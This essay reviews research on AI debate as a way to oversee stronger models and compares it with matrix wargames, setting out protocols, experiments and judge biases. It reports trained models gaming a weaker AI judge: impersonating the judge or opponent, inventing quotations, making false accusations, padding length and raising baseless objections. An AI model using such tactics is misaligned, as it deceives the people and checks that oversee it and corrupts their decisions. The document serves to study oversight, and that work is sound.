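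In the example, Bob says exactly one of the ten claims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being true, but the number is certainly not prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range, her claim about it is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again by dividing that range into ten, his error falls to about one point. She therefore gains very little from an argument she can't defend in detail.

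Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this on average without much more computing power than Alice, as long as she makes few claims at a time. Each additional claim in a round raises their upper limit on his computation about eightfold. Bob can also defeat an honest Alice's true argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. She is sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A proof with 50 steps that must all be correct is much less stable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it.

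There is little evidence yet about whether AI systems can learn to debate this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as provers and estimators on questions about long texts. The estimators' probabilities in a sample debate stayed near 50 per cent, and the provers barely changed their behaviour. They attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. But the models had only one to eight billion parameters and often divided claims incoherently, so the experiment hardly tested the protocol.

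### Experiments before debaters trained to win

Most early debate experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate between people did not significantly improve judges' answers (cited in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). In 2023 Michael and colleagues showed the passage to the debaters but not to the judge. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions. Debate worked better than consultancy when strong human debaters argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

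In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stronger AI debaters and again hid the passage from the judge. To make the debaters more persuasive, they had the model write 16 versions of each argument and chose the one most likely to convince a judge. Both human and AI judges answered more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy or with no help, and the human judges were more accurate than the AI judges.

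Hiding the passage may explain much of this success, because the debaters could show the judge evidence it would otherwise have lacked. Another 2024 paper, led by Zachary Kenton, tested weaker AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic as well, often with nothing hidden. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. It helped most when the judge lacked information, and less reliably when the judge had it but couldn't reason well enough to use it.

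In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps with reasoning. One AI system proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In three of the five pairs of models they tested, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made almost no difference.

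The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, the judges checked much less once it had spoken, and summarised the critic's disagreement as if it were a witness's testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. A later account of the same work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics and concludes that the judge must be above a certain level of ability for debate to help.

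### Training debaters to win

Irving and colleagues proposed training the debaters, which can teach them to argue better but also to exploit a judge's weaknesses. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate copies of itself about hidden passages. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. They found no such gain from training a lone consultant to be more convincing.

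Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment is the best evidence so far about longer training. A Google model, called Alice, answered difficult maths problems and earned a reward when a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. In one version, Alice had no opponent. In the other, a second copy of the model, called Bob, criticised the solution before the judge ruled and earned more when the judge rejected it. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

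Without a critic, Alice learned to deceive the judge. She used authoritative language, declared problems flawed and wrote comments as if she were the judge or Bob. Thirty per cent of the way through training, she was impersonating them in about 90 per cent of her solutions. The judge accepted more and more of her answers while fewer were correct. With Bob in the game, the judge's decisions stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy did not collapse.

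Alice's best accuracy rose less, from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. In practice, avoiding the collapse matters more, because people who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

Bob was often no more honest than Alice. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Giving Alice a reply improved the judge's decisions, although she too began using bold type, capital letters and accusations.

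In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob only for convincing the judge of the truth. He learned slowly, even though he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones in a separate test. This is evidence against the hope that honest arguments will be the easiest way to win. Kenton and colleagues think that without limits on the debaters, debate training will probably teach them to exploit the judge.

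In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many answers and choosing those that did best with the judge. On a set of coding problems, doing this without a critic made the answers more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Also choosing the most effective criticisms made almost no further difference, which suggests that having an opponent matters more than having a very persuasive one. The main experiment covered only 28 questions, and an extra round for replies reduced accuracy on one of its three kinds of problem.

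### Questions that are harder to check

Wargames rarely depend on solving a maths problem. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment on a subject closer to theirs, factual claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Debate improved human judges' accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3 per cent. AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

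Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments from people about unfamiliar science and technology. Each judge chose between two statements, saw a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. The researchers selected judges so that about half started with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate, whereas consultancy made no significant difference. Guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6 per cent is still a poor basis for an important decision.

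The AI judges in this experiment were often more accurate than the human judges to begin with but gained less from hearing the argument. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

These questions were contested or unfamiliar, but they had right answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier experiment by Carro and others, used subjective questions. The effect described in its title might help honest debaters if AI systems' beliefs are usually true. But without right answers, the experiment could measure only persuasion. Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether debate training works when answers can't be checked. They expect judges to find it much harder in those cases to tell sound reasoning from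 arguments that only sound plausible.

### When persuasiveness helped the judge

In several experiments where equally capable debaters argued opposite sides, making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues did this by choosing stronger arguments, and Arnesen and colleagues did it by training the debater. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports a similar result from repeatedly selecting the debating instructions that won most often, but calls it relatively weak evidence that the best debaters would be truthful. Persuasive skill probably helps in these cases because it includes finding good evidence and explaining it clearly, and a debater with the right answer has more good evidence to find.

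Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as consultants, who argue unopposed, became more persuasive. Julian Michael points out in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the study's AI judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time, so the size of the effect may be due more to that judge than to consultancy. The maths experiment without a critic showed a similar danger.

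Adding an opponent doesn't remove the danger if the judge accepts unsupported criticism. Kenton and colleagues describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with baseless objections. The judge's decisions became less reliable, yet the other debater's solutions still improved. This result can be acceptable in AI training, where the developer wants better solutions and can discard the judge's rulings, but it would be a failure in a wargame, where the rulings determine what happens next.

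### Length, order and style

AI judges have biases that a debater can exploit without improving the argument. Elasky and colleagues cite 2023 research by Zheng and others, which found that strong AI judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80 per cent of the time but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own answers. Work summarised in *Thumb on the scale* links this last preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text. Another study cited there found that swapping the order of two answers can change the verdict.

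Debate researchers have fairly simple remedies for some of these biases. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, because their earlier work had found that judges may favour whoever speaks second. They also ran every debate with the arguments in both orders and limited each turn to 100 words. Style is harder to control for. Bold type and confident bluffs could sway Kenton and colleagues' judge even when the debaters kept to the word limit.

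Matrix games have the same problems with the order and length of arguments. The player who proposes the move speaks first, and in some versions also speaks last. A facilitator could alternate who has the last word and give each side the same time. A model's bias in favour of its own writing matters only when the umpire is an AI system, but it would matter a great deal in that case if some players used the same model to write their arguments.

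### Debate and matrix games side by side

| Feature | AI debate | Matrix game |
|---|---|---|
| Sides | Usually two, with opposite interests | Often six or more, with mixed interests |
| Judge | An outsider who knows less than the debaters | An umpire, or the participants themselves |
| Evidence | Often a text, program or calculation that someone can check | Briefings and a map, plus many claims that nobody can check |
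| Correct answer | Known to the researchers in most experiments | Usually none |
| Decision | Which answer is right | How likely the action is to succeed |
| Training to win | Sometimes thousands of debates | A few turns, or a few games |
| Dice | None | A roll settles the result |
| Later turns | Each debate normally starts afresh | Successful arguments become facts |

The dice make a single persuasive speech less powerful. Such a speech can turn a certain loss into a certain win in a debate, while one undeserved reason in a matrix game changes the result of an evenly balanced move only about one time in seven. But the dice don't correct the skewed odds, and they make the mistake harder to notice, because a bad plan that succeeds may have been lucky.

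Errors do more damage in a matrix game than in debate because they carry over into later turns. If a judge is right 90 per cent of the time, a wrong verdict in one of six separate debates doesn't make the other five less reliable. But if six rulings in a wargame depend on each other, the chance that all six are right is only 53 per cent (0.9⁶). Irving and colleagues suggest holding one debate for each action when an AI system acts in the world, which would make debate more like a wargame and give it the same problem.

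### Which findings carry over

Of the findings on AI debate, the danger of unopposed argument applies best to wargames, because it appears with both human and AI judges and on several kinds of question. Mouat's rule that a move succeeds automatically if nobody objects is a form of consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side, except that the judge accepts the move without weighing the argument for it.

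Elasky and colleagues' finding about checking probably applies to people too. An objection helps only if the participants examine it, and a group that takes an officer's word for the depth of a river instead of checking the map may gain nothing from hearing another officer disagree.

Obfuscated arguments have a close equivalent in matrix games. Suppose a player proposes a coalition operation with 20 steps, each of which seems 95 per cent likely to work. If the steps are independent and all must work, the operation has a 36 per cent chance of success. An experienced opponent may be sure that something will go wrong without knowing what, but only specific objections count under the usual rules. Estimative probability handles this better because the opponent can write a low figure on a card without naming the flaw, much as the estimator does in prover-estimator debate.

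The mathematical guarantees of AI debate don't apply to wargames. They require a dispute to end in something the judge can check, but an argument about whether a garrison will surrender usually ends in another opinion. The method of narrowing down a dispute about a simulation also fails once chance affects the result, because two honest players could agree about every cause and still expect different outcomes.

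We also can't infer much about human players from the results of training. A model may practise against the same judge thousands of times, so it has far more opportunity to learn both good arguments and tricks. People in a six-turn game may notice that their group likes historical examples, but they are unlikely to discover anything like Alice's impersonation of the judge. AI players trained over many games against an AI umpire might well discover such a trick.

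### What each could borrow

A matrix game could guarantee every important move an opponent, as debate does. The facilitator would appoint someone to argue against each of these moves, preferably a person who knows the subject and does not benefit from the result. Elasky and colleagues found that one independent criticism gave most of the benefit and that further replies added almost nothing, so the exchange need not take long. Replies may be worth the time when the participants know little about the subject, since they helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' study.

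Wargames could also easily copy Carro and colleagues' practice of asking judges before and after a debate. Participants would write down a move's chance of success when they first hear it and again after the arguments. If the median rises from 40 to 70 per cent, the facilitator can ask which claim changed people's minds and whether anyone can check it. The first estimates would also record the views of people who later give way. In Carro and colleagues' panels of similar judges, minority members who were right changed their answers more often than those who were wrong, even when they had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels with more varied members, so there is reason to invite people with different backgrounds.

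Debate researchers could have several judges use estimative probability on questions without a clear yes or no. Kenton and colleagues already do something similar by asking the same judge eight times and rewarding the debaters by their share of the votes. This averages out the judge's inconsistency between votes, but it doesn't correct a preference for long answers that affects all eight. Judges from different developers might share fewer such preferences.

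Matrix games also separate established facts from assumptions, and debate could do the same. For example, a program could check that a quotation appears in Alice's solution before Bob is allowed to use it against her. That would have stopped some of his fabrications without limiting how much he could write. *Thumb on the scale* lists 11 wargaming practices that might improve AI judging, but its experiment tested only some of them, and it tested them on wargame moves rather than on grading AI systems' work.

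Wargamers could also copy the basic design of debate experiments. A facilitator would take claims about an obscure historical campaign, such as that a besieged town surrendered before relief arrived, and assign players at random to argue the true or the false side. Some groups would hear only one side and others both. Comparing the groups' estimates with the historical record would show how often persuasive players mislead a group on the kinds of question that come up in matrix games, and how much hearing an opponent helps.
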